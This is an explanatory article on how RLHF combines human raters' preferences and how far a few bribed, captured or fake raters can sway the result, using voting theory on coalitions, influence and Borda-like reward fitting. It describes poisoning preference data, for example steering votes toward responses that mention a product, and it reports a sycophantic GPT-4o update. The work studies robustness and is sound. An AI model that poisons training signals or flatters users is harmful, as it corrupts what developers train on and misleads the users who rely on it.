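# Sensitivity of aggregated human feedback to a few manipulated raters

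## How raters' choices become a training signal

Developers train AI language models partly on human judgments of quality. People read pairs of model outputs and mark the better one, and a training procedure then adjusts the model to produce more of the kind of output people preferred. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person who judges outputs for training is a rater (papers also say annotator, labeler or crowdworker), and the procedure that turns many raters' judgments into one ranking, score or trained model is an aggregation rule. How much a few dishonest, bribed or fake raters can change the result, even in a pool of thousands of judgments, depends on the aggregation rule and on how the developer divides the work. Voting theorists have long studied much the same question about ballots, and statisticians have studied it about contaminated data.

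In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) breaks the process into four steps. Raters compare or rank outputs. If several raters judged the same outputs, the developer combines their judgments. The developer then fits a reward model, which can score any output, and finally uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that score well.

### From a comparison to a trained model

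*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic carried out the first step, collecting comparisons from raters. Raters held text conversations with a model and saw two candidate responses at each turn. Those working on helpfulness chose the more helpful and honest response, while others tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful one. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons, and the project gathered roughly 160,000 in total. Raters could mark how strongly they preferred a response, but the team dropped comparisons with the weakest marking and gave the rest equal weight. A rater could therefore gain weight by supplying more comparisons, but not by exaggerating a preference that was already strong.

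When several people judge the same pair of responses, Coyne notes, the developer can pass on either the majority label or the share of votes. If four of five raters prefer response A, the majority label is the same as if all five had, while the share, 0.8, records the disagreement. In conversations like Anthropic's, the person chatting makes the choice alone, so choices are pooled later, when a model is fitted to them.

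That fit usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each response a score r and assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. If A's score is 1 higher, the chance is about 73%. Fitting uses the formula in reverse to estimate the gap from raters' choices. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the gap that best explains their choices is ln(73/27), or about 0.99. Adding ten to every score doesn't change the predictions, because the formula uses only the gaps between scores.

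Given many comparisons, the developer looks for the scores that maximize the average log-probability of the raters' choices, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each comparison adds one term to that average, and nothing in the term identifies the rater. A rater who made 2,000 comparisons therefore contributes 100 times as many terms as one who made 20.

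The scores come from a neural network, typically a language model whose final output layer the developer has replaced with one that produces a single number. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features of the text, and the developer fits the weights by logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features. Comparisons on one prompt can therefore shift the scores of other texts with similar features, including texts no rater has seen. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models for helpfulness very accurately predicted how often crowdworkers chose one response over another. This accuracy is relative to the raters they had, and a reward model can predict the choices of a manipulated pool just as accurately.

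The last step trains the policy, meaning the language model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The developer maximizes

expected score − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where the reference is usually the model as it stood before this stage, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old, and τ sets the price of moving. Liu and colleagues explain the penalty by the imperfection of the reward model: without it, the policy may drift toward outputs that exploit errors in the scores. Bai and colleagues also repeated the whole cycle, roughly every week for about five weeks, so that the choices of earlier raters shaped the responses that later raters saw.

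Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets to a policy without a separate reward model. The objective above has a known best solution: take the reference probability of each response, multiply it by e^(r/τ), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives

r = τ × ln(policy probability / reference probability) + a constant

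and the constant is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts two scores. The developer can put this expression straight into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the policy until it predicts the raters' choices. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the policy has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. The implied gap is 0.1 × ln 4, about 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that a rater prefers A. DPO removes a stage of the pipeline but not the dependence on raters, and experimenters have managed to poison both kinds of training.

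### Where human ratings enter training now

Raters are no longer the only source of reward. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model compares the outputs instead of a rater. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks the output, such as by running code against tests or comparing a mathematical answer with the known one. Liu and colleagues treat both as extensions of RLHF. Neither method needs a person to judge each output, but a developer may have trained the AI judge on human comparisons, in which case manipulated ratings would affect the final model through that judge.

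Developers' recent documents show that people still rate outputs. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes engaging workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European market about Claude Opus 5, lists preference data used during reinforcement learning and synthetic data from other models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* includes human-preference data among the post-training material. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists data created by vendors and experienced professionals, users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT, and synthetic data, but doesn't mention ratings by name. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's summary gives the fraction of the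 reward that comes from people, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight ratings carry in a 2026 model.

Ordinary users also act as raters when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. According to Anthropic's summary, chats that users rate this way may be used in training. OpenAI used such votes in an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, after which the model became sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. OpenAI later wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on these votes, and that this and other changes may together have caused the problem. It also admitted that the changes had weakened the influence of its "primary reward signal" (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI did not attribute the problem to dishonest voting, but the votes had influenced a deployed model, and people the developer has never vetted can cast them.

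### How few people do the rating

A few raters can produce most of the data even when the pool is large. Bai and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and found that roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data, an average of about 4% each. The team then assessed these workers, mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, kept a selected list, and hired more people through a second platform, Upwork, so the 80% figure describes only one stage of the project.

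This kind of skew is common in crowdsourcing. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) found that the busiest 20% of workers did about 90% of the tasks in each of three image-labeling projects, which had between 2,179 and 3,913 workers each. In the project that collected image descriptions, the busiest 1%, some 27 people, averaged 5,455 tasks each, or about 24% of the total. This is partly because workers usually choose their own tasks, as Jain, Das Sarma and colleagues (2017) report in *Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics*, a study of a marketplace with over 70,000 workers. That marketplace also let customers cap the number of tasks one worker could attempt in a batch, so developers can limit the concentration to some extent.

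The skew persists in *Hotter and Colder* (2025), which labeled sentiment in Icelandic blog comments. Its 170 labelers contributed a mean of 113.7 labels each but a median of 27.5. Preference datasets vary more. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, in which each of 10,461 pairs received four judgments from a pool of 227 raters, an average of about 184 judgments per rater. Half of the judgments came from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. In the dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the work is spread much more evenly across raters than in Anthropic's early one. Its 3,603 raters in five countries completed a median of 26 conversations, and nobody completed more than 249. Those numbers imply at least 47,000 conversations, so the busiest rater supplied at most about half a percent of them, and the busiest twenty together supplied less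 than a tenth.

It is unclear which pattern is closer to current commercial practice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that professional workforces now generate the datasets for the most popular models. A professional workforce might divide the work more evenly than a marketplace, since an employer can assign it, but the workforce could also be small.

When a few raters do much of the work, 1% of raters can supply very different shares of the training data, depending on which raters they are. Suppose 1,000 raters make 100,000 comparisons, with the ten busiest making 2,000 each and the other 990 making about 81 each. An outsider who controls the ten busiest controls 20% of the comparisons. Ten raters picked at random would supply 1% on average, and ten picked from the other 990 would supply about 0.8%. A claim that training tolerates 5% corruption is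 reassuring in the last two cases but useless in the first, unless the claim is about the share of raters and the aggregation rule counts raters rather than comparisons.

A developer can average within each rater first and then across raters, so that the ten busiest of 1,000 raters have 1% of the weight however much they work. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) computes a summary statistic twice, once weighting every pair equally and once weighting every rater equally. The results differ by less than one point in each category, so the prolific raters in that data did not shift the averages much. However, weighting raters equally discards much of what diligent raters contribute, and it makes each additional account more valuable to somebody who can create accounts cheaply.

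### Careless, biased, strategic, captured and fake raters

A careless rater clicks without reading. If the errors are close to random, they add noise to the signal without biasing it, and developers can catch much of the problem early. Hata and colleagues found that workers' accuracy barely changed over months, and that the average quality of a worker's first five tasks predicted the quality of their last tenth to within 3.4% on average.

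A biased rater gives sincere judgments that tend to err in the same direction. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's project often preferred responses with broken web addresses because they did not check whether the addresses worked. Hiring more people with the same habit would make this mistaken preference look more certain.

Strategic raters misreport their judgments to get an outcome they prefer. Someone who wants models to give short answers might mark every long answer as worse, including those they privately think better. A captured rater serves the goal of an outsider, who controls the rater's judgments through bribery, infiltration or a stolen account. A fake rater is an account with no separate person behind it, and one operator may run many. Fake and captured accounts count the same when tallying the votes an outsider controls, but the outsider faces different obstacles in getting them.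 Bribery and theft work only on existing raters, whereas fake accounts enlarge the pool, and the main obstacle to creating them is the identity check at sign-up.

Researchers who prove robustness often assume that bad raters are Byzantine, meaning they may report anything, whatever their motive. A guarantee against a given number of Byzantine raters also holds against the same number of careless or bribed ones, though most bad raters are less cunning than this assumption allows.

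Screening for carelessness does little against deliberate manipulation, because a manipulated rater can answer honestly whenever a check seems likely. An unusual vote is also weak evidence of manipulation, because people acting in good faith often disagree. Bai and colleagues measured only about 63% agreement between their crowdworkers and Anthropic's own researchers, when chance would give 50%. The team had vetted workers on their writing, not their choices, so someone who wrote well but chose dishonestly could have passed.

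### Rules for combining judgments

How much damage manipulated raters can do depends on the rule used to combine raters' choices. A majority comparison picks whichever of two responses more raters prefer. A Condorcet winner is a response that wins the majority comparison against every other response. There may not be one, since A can beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. The Borda count gives a response one point for each alternative that a rater ranks below it, and adds the points over all raters.

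These rules can disagree even when every rater is honest. Suppose three raters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. A beats both B and C by three to two, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B wins the Borda count, with seven points to A's six and C's two. The standard training method, a Bradley–Terry fit to pooled comparisons, behaves much like a Borda count when raters compare all pairs equally often, so choosing that method also means choosing a voting rule.

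When raters give numbers instead of rankings, the developer can take the mean, which is the sum divided by the number of raters, or the median, which is the middle value once the numbers are in order. Five raters who give 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8 produce a mean of 7.2 and a median of 7. If one of the raters who gave an 8 reports 0 instead, the mean drops to 5.6 but the median stays at 7.

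## When one rater or a small group decides a majority vote

A majority vote between two responses is the simplest aggregation rule, and its sensitivity is the easiest to calculate. Suppose an odd number n of raters each choose response A or response B. One rater's choice changes the result only if the others split evenly. To calculate how often this happens, most of the theory assumes that each rater chooses A or B with equal probability, independently of the others. This assumption is poor when raters compare a good response with a bad one, but more realistic when the two are about equally good, which is also when an outsider can most easily overturn the vote.

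### One rater's influence

A rater is pivotal if changing their vote, with all the others fixed, would change the outcome. A rater's influence is the probability that they are pivotal when the others vote at random. *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (O'Donnell, 2014) credits the geneticist Penrose with the idea and the lawyer Banzhaf with popularizing it.

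With 101 raters, one rater is pivotal when the other 100 split 50–50. Those 100 can vote in 2^100 equally likely ways, and C(100, 50) of these are even splits, where C(100, 50) is the number of ways to choose 50 people out of 100. The probability is about 0.08. For any odd n,

influence = C(n−1, (n−1)/2) / 2^(n−1) ≈ √(2 / (πn))

where the approximation comes from Stirling's formula for large factorials. Influence falls slowly as the pool grows. It is 0.375 with five raters and still 0.025 with 1,001, and halving it takes four times as many raters. For an election with 100 million voters, Heilman (2021), in *Designing Stable Elections*, puts it at around one in ten thousand.

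A captured rater who always votes for A raises A's chance of winning by half the rater's influence, because an honest rater would have voted for A half the time anyway. With 101 raters, A's chance rises from 50% to 54%.

These results assume that each rater is equally likely to prefer A or B. If each of the other 1,000 raters in a pool of 1,001 instead prefers A with probability 55%, the chance of an exact tie among them drops from about 1 in 40 to about 1 in 6,000.

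Some rules give raters unequal influence. Heilman's example is the United Nations Security Council, where a resolution needs the votes of all five permanent members and at least four of the ten others. A permanent member's vote decides the result in 848 of the 16,384 ways the other 14 members can vote, and a non-permanent member's vote does so in only 84. Under a simple majority of the 15 members, each member's vote would decide the result in 3,432. Every member has less influence under the Council's rule than under majority rule, mainly because random votes hardly ever pass a resolution. A rule can therefore look robust just because it nearly always produces the same result, so theorists usually compare only balanced rules, under which each option wins half the time when the votes are random.

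Influence measures what a rater could do if they knew how everyone else had voted. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) describes a rule in which the majority of the other raters determines the outcome if rater 1 votes A, and the minority determines it if rater 1 votes B. Rater 1 is always pivotal but can't favor either outcome without seeing the other votes. Under majority rule, however, a captured rater who wants A to win should vote for A whatever the others do. The same is true under any monotone rule, where an extra vote for A never hurts A. Hiding raters' votes from one another therefore doesn't stop a captured rater from voting as instructed.

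### Random errors

Suppose that careless clicks or software bugs reverse each vote independently with probability d. Noise stability is the probability that these errors leave the outcome unchanged minus the probability that they change it.

To find it for majority, count each vote for A as +1 and each vote for B as −1, so that the sign of the sum gives the winner. Let X be the sum of the intended votes and Y the sum of the recorded ones. With many raters, both sums closely follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 1 − 2d. Errors change the outcome when X and Y have opposite signs. Two bell-curve variables with correlation ρ behave like the shadows of two equally long arrows on a randomly turned axis, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. The shadows point in opposite directions with probability equal to that angle divided by π. This is Sheppard's formula:

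chance of a changed outcome ≈ arccos(1 − 2d) / π

If errors reverse 1% of votes, the outcome changes about 6.4% of the time. The size of the pool doesn't appear in the formula, because the typical lead and the typical change in that lead from errors both grow with the square root of the number of votes. When the fraction of reversed votes, d, is small, the chance of a changed outcome is close to (2/π)√d, so making errors a hundred times rarer makes changed outcomes only ten times rarer.

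Grouping the votes makes the outcome more sensitive to errors. By a formula that Mossel gives, if each of many large teams takes its own majority and a majority of teams then decides, a 1% error rate changes the outcome about 16% of the time. The US electoral college works roughly like this. Heilman reports simulations in which small random errors were more than four times as likely to change its result as that of a plain majority vote. Deliberate changes to a few votes can also reverse the result. In 2000, switching 269 votes in Florida would have reversed a presidential election in which the national totals differed by about half a million. A developer's results have the same weakness if teams of raters first settle each comparison among themselves and the developer then counts each team as one vote.

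Could another rule do better than majority? One that always picks A never changes its outcome, and one that follows a single rater changes it only 1% of the time when d is 1%. Neither is much use for combining judgments. The Majority Is Stablest theorem excludes such rules and shows that, among those left, none does noticeably better than majority. Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz (2008), in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*, proved it after two of them, Mossel and O'Donnell, had conjectured it with colleagues in 2004. In terms of changed outcomes, it runs as follows. Fix an error rate d below one half and a small tolerance ε. Then there is a number τ such that, for every balanced rule under which no rater's influence exceeds τ, independent errors change the outcome with probability at least

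arccos(1 − 2d) / π − ε

when raters vote like independent fair coins. Heilman describes an extension to raters who all prefer A with some other common probability. The best rule is then a majority with a shifted threshold, compared with other rules that give A the same overall chance of winning.

The theorem is more useful as a statement about limits than as a guarantee for a particular pool. Mossel gives a formula for τ that includes an unstated constant. If that constant is one, and d and ε are both 1%, τ has more than 100,000 zeros after the decimal point. No pool of human raters could satisfy that condition. Sheppard's formula for majority doesn't have this problem, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

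### Votes that an outsider chooses

Majority Is Stablest covers only independent errors. When 10,001 raters choose between A and B by fair coin flips, the lead is typically about 100 votes. Reversing 100 votes at random typically moves the lead by only about 20, because errors favoring A mostly cancel those favoring B. An outsider who switches 100 votes from A to B moves it by 200, which is enough to overturn a typical lead for A.

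The outsider's power also depends on when they choose which votes to control. If they capture ten of 1,001 raters before the vote, those ten can decide the outcome whenever the other 991 produce a lead smaller than ten. This happens 25% of the time, so the outsider's side wins 62% of the time instead of 50%. If the outsider sees all the votes and then picks ten to change, they can overturn any lead below 20, because each change takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Such leads occur 47% of the time. The table gives the corresponding figures for other pools in which the outsider, or chance, affects 1% of the votes.

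| Raters | Votes affected | Random errors change the outcome | Group captured in advance can decide it | Votes picked afterwards can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 5% | 8% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 10 | 6% | 25% | 47% |
| 10,001 | 100 | 6% | 69% | 95% |

When two responses are evenly matched, adding raters does not reduce the effect of random errors, and it helps an outsider who controls a fixed percentage of the raters. The number of raters the outsider controls grows in proportion to the total number n, while the typical vote margin between the responses grows only in proportion to √n.

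Voting theorists use the term "margin of victory" for the number of changes that the better-informed outsider needs, which is the smallest number of ballots that must change for the winner to change. If A beats B by 520 votes to 481, the margin of victory is 20. The closely related bribery problem is to find how few ballots must change to make one particular option win. Despite the name "bribery", someone who pays raters before they vote is in the position of the outsider with a fixed group. The margin of victory is more relevant to an intruder who can edit a finished set of labels.

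Majority is also the best balanced rule when the votes to change are picked after everyone has voted. Heilman proves that, for any odd number of raters n and any number of changes k, no balanced rule has fewer combinations of votes in which k changes can alter the outcome. The proof treats each combination as a corner of an n-dimensional cube and joins two corners if they differ in one vote. A balanced rule assigns half of the corners to A, and k changes can alter the outcome at any corner within k steps of one with the opposite outcome. By Harper's inequality, a geometric result, no set of that size has fewer corners near its boundary than the set where A has more votes than B. Unlike Majority Is Stablest, this result needs no limit on any rater's influence. Majority is still not safe, and no balanced rule with 1,001 raters can achieve a lower figure than the 47% in the table.

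### The square-root threshold

Procaccia and Rosenschein showed in 2007 that √n is the critical size for a coalition trying to change the result of a vote among n people. According to the summary in Walsh's *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009), this holds for most rules that award points by position and for a wide range of vote distributions. As n grows, the coalition's chance of changing the result tends to zero if its size grows more slowly than √n, and to one if it grows faster. Xia and Conitzer then proved a similar result for generalized scoring rules, which include nearly every common voting rule, including majority. If votes are uniformly random and the coalition has size n^p, with p between one half and one, its chance of failure shrinks exponentially in n^(2p−1). Neither result settled what happens when the coalition's size is a constant multiple of √n.

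Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2018), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, filled this gap. They make four assumptions:

- The number of options stays fixed as the pool grows.
- The rule counts ballots without regard to who cast them.
- Voters draw their ballots independently from one distribution, in which every possible ballot has at least a probability δ.
- Every option keeps at least a probability ε of winning, however large the pool becomes.

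Under these assumptions, a coalition of c√n members chosen in advance can elect any option with probability as close to one as desired, if the constant c is large enough.

The proof uses concentration, the tendency of a quantity that depends a little on each of many independent inputs to stay near its average. Here the quantity is the number of ballots that would have to change for A to win, starting from a random combination of votes. Changing one ballot alters this number by at most one, so by a standard inequality it rarely differs from its average by more than a few multiples of √n. The number is zero whenever A already wins, which happens with probability at least ε, so the average must be of order √n or smaller. Almost every combination of votes is therefore within about √n ballots of a win for A. The same argument works for every other option.

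So far the argument shows only that some set of about √n ballots would be enough. The proof uses the minimum probability δ to extend this to a coalition chosen in advance. A coalition several times larger than √n almost certainly contains enough people who intended to cast each kind of ballot. The rule ignores names, so it doesn't matter which of the people with a given ballot switch, and the coalition can make all the necessary changes itself.

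The argument is very general, and its constants are loose. With two options, raters who vote by fair coin flip, and a 95% chance of control, the formula gives a c of about 115. A coalition of 115√n raters would be larger than the whole pool unless the pool had more than about 13,000 raters. For majority vote, direct calculation gives a coalition of about 2√n, or around 60 raters in a pool of 1,001.

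Mossel and colleagues also show that under any generalized scoring rule, a coalition's chance of success rises smoothly with its size c, with no abrupt change at √n. For small c, even the best-chosen coalition's chance of changing the outcome is at most proportional to c. In the pool of 1,001, coalitions of 10, 32, and 63 get the result they want 62%, 85%, and 98% of the time, respectively. Walsh had already seen such smooth curves in simulations of the veto rule with three candidates. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) found that a coalition of about √n, voting in unison, could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time. The protection against small coalitions requires the extra condition on the rule. For example, a rule that makes A win whenever the number of votes for A is even ignores who cast each vote and is balanced for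 odd n, yet changing any single vote reverses the outcome.

### When raters clearly prefer one response

The fourth assumption fails once raters have a real preference. Among 1,000 fair-coin raters, the winning side gets on average about 13 votes more than half. If each rater prefers A with probability 55%, A gets 550 votes on average, which is 50 more than half. With 100,000 raters, the two margins over half are about 126 and 5,000 votes. As the pool grows, B's chance of winning without a coalition goes to zero, and Mossel and colleagues note that a coalition must then grow in proportion to the number of raters to elect B.

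At 55% support for A, the outsider would need to reverse about 5% of the votes to change the majority, whatever the size of the pool. If they have to capture raters before knowing how each would vote, they need about 9%, because 45% of the captured raters would have chosen B anyway. Among 1,001 raters, ten well-chosen changes can reverse the majority 47% of the time when each vote is a fair coin flip, but only about 0.5% of the time at 55% support.

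A large pool therefore protects clear preferences well but close calls badly. Reversing one close call may do little harm, since the raters hardly preferred one response to the other. It is more dangerous if an outsider reverses many of them in the same direction, for example by always favoring the response that mentions a certain product. A model trained on those votes could learn a preference that the honest raters never had.

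### When raters influence one another

Independence is a strong assumption too. Heilman concedes that friends will probably read similar news and share similar views, though treating a very large electorate as independent voters is somewhat plausible. Raters who work from the same guidelines, or discuss hard cases in the same forum, are more like the friends than the electorate.

Influence can be a misleading measure when votes are correlated. Mossel considers a group that always votes unanimously, for the better option with probability p and for the worse one otherwise. With three or more voters, nobody is ever pivotal, so every voter's influence is zero. But the majority is right only with probability p, no matter how many people vote, and whatever sways the whole group determines the outcome.

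Mossel therefore also uses a different measure, the effect of a voter, which is the chance that A wins when that voter chooses A minus the chance that A wins when the voter chooses B. In the group that always votes alike, each effect is 1. Small effects do limit the chance that a majority is wrong, even if the votes are correlated. If each voter is right with probability p above one half, and no voter's effect exceeds δ, that chance is at most δp(1−p)/(p−½). For p = 0.6 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 12%. Only majority rules, with or without weights, have a guarantee of this kind. However, an effect measures correlation, not control, so somebody who always votes for the expected winner may have a large effect without ever being pivotal.

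*Thoughts on Noise and Quantum Computation* (Kalai, 2018), a paper about quantum computers, uses the analogy of an election in which the effect of errors depends heavily on where they enter. Voters belong to communities, and each receives an independent signal, A or B, with equal probability. They then see how their community leans. If one side has a decisive lead, the members on the other side switch. A lead is decisive if independent fair coins would produce one at least as large in that direction with probability at most some small q.

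In an example with 10,000 voters in 100 communities of 100 and q = 0.1, a community tips when at least 57 of its signals agree, and all 100 members then vote the same way. On average, about 19 communities tip. Their block votes dominate the total, so the typical lead is over 400 votes, compared with about 100 for independent voters. Miscounting 1% of the final votes changes the outcome only about 1.5% of the time, compared with 6.4% for independent voters. But reversing 1% of the original signals changes the outcome roughly 14% of the time, because it pushes some communities over the threshold and pulls others back. Kalai shows that this contrast becomes extreme as the communities grow in number and size and q shrinks. Even small errors in the signals then randomize the result, while miscounting 40% of the votes almost never changes it.

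The same mechanism multiplies the power of captured voters who act early. Suppose a community has 54 signals for A and 46 for B. If three captured members declare for A instead of B, the count rises to 57 and the whole community then votes for A. Capturing three members has gained A 46 votes. An audit of the final votes would find nothing wrong, since each person really did vote that way. If raters form their views by talking to one another or reading a shared document, counting captured ballots can seriously understate an outsider's power. Kalai's example is constructed, and how far real raters behave like its communities is an empirical question. Having raters judge separately, before any discussion, removes this channel of influence.

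### Limits on every two-option rule

In the 1980s, Ben-Or and Linial asked whether another rule could resist manipulation better than majority vote, which √n captured raters can sway when the vote is close. They were studying how computers on a network can agree on a random bit when some of them are faulty. Their model assumes the worst case, in which the captured raters see everyone else's votes before choosing their own. Under a monotone rule, seeing those votes does not help them force a particular result, so the limits below also hold for raters who vote without seeing the others.

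Under Ben-Or and Linial's best-known rule, tribes, a small group can control the outcome even though each rater has little influence. With 896 raters divided into 128 tribes of seven, A wins if at least one tribe is unanimous for A. If votes are random, A wins about 63% of the time, so the rule is roughly balanced. A rater is pivotal only if the other six members of their tribe all vote for A and no other tribe is unanimous for A. This happens about 0.6% of the time, compared with 2.7% for a majority vote of about the same size. But an outsider who captures all seven members of one tribe can make A win every time. Making B win every time requires capturing one rater in each tribe, 128 in all.

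Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved in 1988 that under any balanced rule, some rater has an influence of at least a constant times log n / n, so no such rule can push every influence much lower than tribes does. *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani, 2026) explains how this limits resistance to coalitions. Under a monotone rule, fixing the most influential rater's vote at A raises A's chance of winning by half of that rater's influence. Applying the theorem repeatedly to the remaining raters gains at least something of order log n / n at each step, so a coalition of order n / log n raters can force whichever outcome it wants with probability close to one. This limit applies to every balanced two-option rule, and the coalition's share of the pool shrinks toward zero as n grows.

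Ajtai and Linial showed that some nearly balanced rules come close to the n / log n limit. Under these rules, a coalition must have at least a constant times n / (log n)² raters to shift either option's chance of winning by more than a small chosen amount. For large n, this is far more than the √n that majority can withstand. With a million raters, base-2 logarithms and all constants set to one, √n is 1,000, n / (log n)² is about 2,500 and n / log n is about 50,000. The true constants could change this order, so the advantage over majority is certain only for sufficiently large pools.

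This is consistent with Heilman's result that majority is the best balanced rule against chosen changes, because the two results assume that the outsider chooses at different times. Ajtai and Linial's rules resist every coalition fixed before the vote, but an outsider who sees all the votes and then changes the most useful ones succeeds at least as often against these rules as against majority. These rules must also treat raters differently according to their position because, by Mossel and colleagues' theorem, a coalition of order √n can control any balanced rule that doesn't depend on who cast each vote.

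Coalitions of nearly half the pool can almost always force the outcome they want, but under some rules they fail more often than under majority. *Functions without influential coalitions* (Kahn and Kalai, 2013) constructs balanced rules under which the probability that a coalition of, say, 49% fails to force a given outcome shrinks only as a power of n, the number of raters. Under majority, that probability shrinks exponentially. *Influential coalitions for Boolean Functions* (Bourgain, Kahn and Kalai, 2014) shows that large coalitions can also force very unlikely outcomes. If an outcome's probability is at least some fixed negative power of n, a coalition of a fixed share somewhat below half can bring it about more than 90% of the time.

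Raters don't always vote with equal odds or choose between only two answers. Filmus and Hatami (2019), in *Biasing Boolean Functions and Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols over Arbitrary Product Distributions*, extend the bound on coalition size to voters who each have their own bias, though the coalition is slightly larger. If raters can send longer messages, such as a score from 1 to 100, a coalition may be able to force only one of the two outcomes. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani give an example in which n raters each pick one of n numbers at random, and A wins only if nobody picks zero. Any single rater can make B win by picking zero, but a small coalition can barely raise A's chance of winning. They also prove that a coalition of order n / √(log n) can always force at least one of the outcomes, however long the messages are. For monotone rules, *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$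 via the Junta Theorem* (2026) improves this to order n / log n, the same as for yes-or-no votes.

Replacing majority with a rule that better resists coalitions also reduces accuracy. If each rater independently picks the better response with the same probability p above one half, and either response is equally likely to be the better one, no rule picks the better response more often than majority does. Mossel shows that as p rises from one half, a monotone rule's accuracy initially improves at a rate equal to the sum of all raters' influences, and that majority has the largest possible sum. The influence that makes a rater worth bribing also lets many weak honest preferences add up. If each rater is right 51% of the time, a majority of 897 raters is right about 73% of the time, while the tribes rule with 896 raters is right only about 55% of the time.

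## How far a few ballots move different voting rules

When raters judge more than two responses, each rater's judgments form a ballot that ranks all the responses, and different aggregation rules can produce different winners from the same ballots. An outsider who wants B to beat A can use the whole ballot, including the positions of responses that have no chance of winning.

### Why the standard fit behaves like a Borda count

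*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit raters' pooled comparisons rank responses in the same order as a Borda count.

The proof is short. Let p(A, C) be the share of raters who prefer A to C. At the best-fitting scores, nudging A's score up or down no longer improves the fit. For the Bradley–Terry formula, this condition works out to

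sum over all C of (predicted chance that A beats C) = sum over all C of p(A, C)

where C runs over every response except A. The right-hand side is A's Borda count divided by the number of raters. The left-hand side depends only on the scores. If A has a higher score than B, A has a better predicted chance against every other opponent and more than an even chance against B, so A's total is higher too. Sorting by score and sorting by Borda count therefore give the same order. The order also survives the penalty on large scores that developers add to stop the score of a response that always wins from growing without limit. In a synthetic test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the fitted scores closely followed the Borda count.

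The Borda winner matters because training steers the model toward it. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that without the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the best policy always gives the response with the highest Borda count. Under DPO, where the policy implies the scores, training raises the Borda winner's probability by the largest factor, though a response that the reference model strongly favored may still be more likely.

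This winner need not be the Condorcet winner, the response that a majority of raters prefers to each alternative. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. A is the Condorcet winner, but B gets the highest score because it wins 65% of its comparisons on average, while A wins 60%.

### When the equivalence fails

The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of responses comes up equally often. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) warns that the result may not hold when some pairs come up more often than others. In the example above, B scores highest under even sampling. If raters see A and B together more than 1.5 times as often as each of the other pairs, A scores highest instead, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed. Whoever chooses the pairs therefore has some control over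 the result.

The proof also assumes that each response can have any score, whereas a real reward model computes scores from features of the text. Suppose the score must be proportional to length, and every rater ranks a 200-word answer first, a 100-word answer second and a 300-word answer third. The Borda count puts the 200-word answer first. A score proportional to length can only put the shortest or the longest answer first, and the best fit puts the 100-word answer first, even though every rater prefers the 200-word answer.

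Better features would fix this case but not every case. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that the fit can contradict a unanimous preference even when a weighted sum of the features describes each rater perfectly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates their result. A true Borda count never contradicts a unanimous preference, because a response that everyone prefers to another always earns more points.

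Features can also be too coarse to tell two responses apart. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two-thirds of raters prefer the first response to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. If the first and third responses have the same features, the reward model predicts an even split between them. If the features distinguish all three, no set of scores can fit the cycle. More detailed features reduce the first kind of error but can increase the second. In experiments with preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, an intermediate level of detail often gave the smallest total error.

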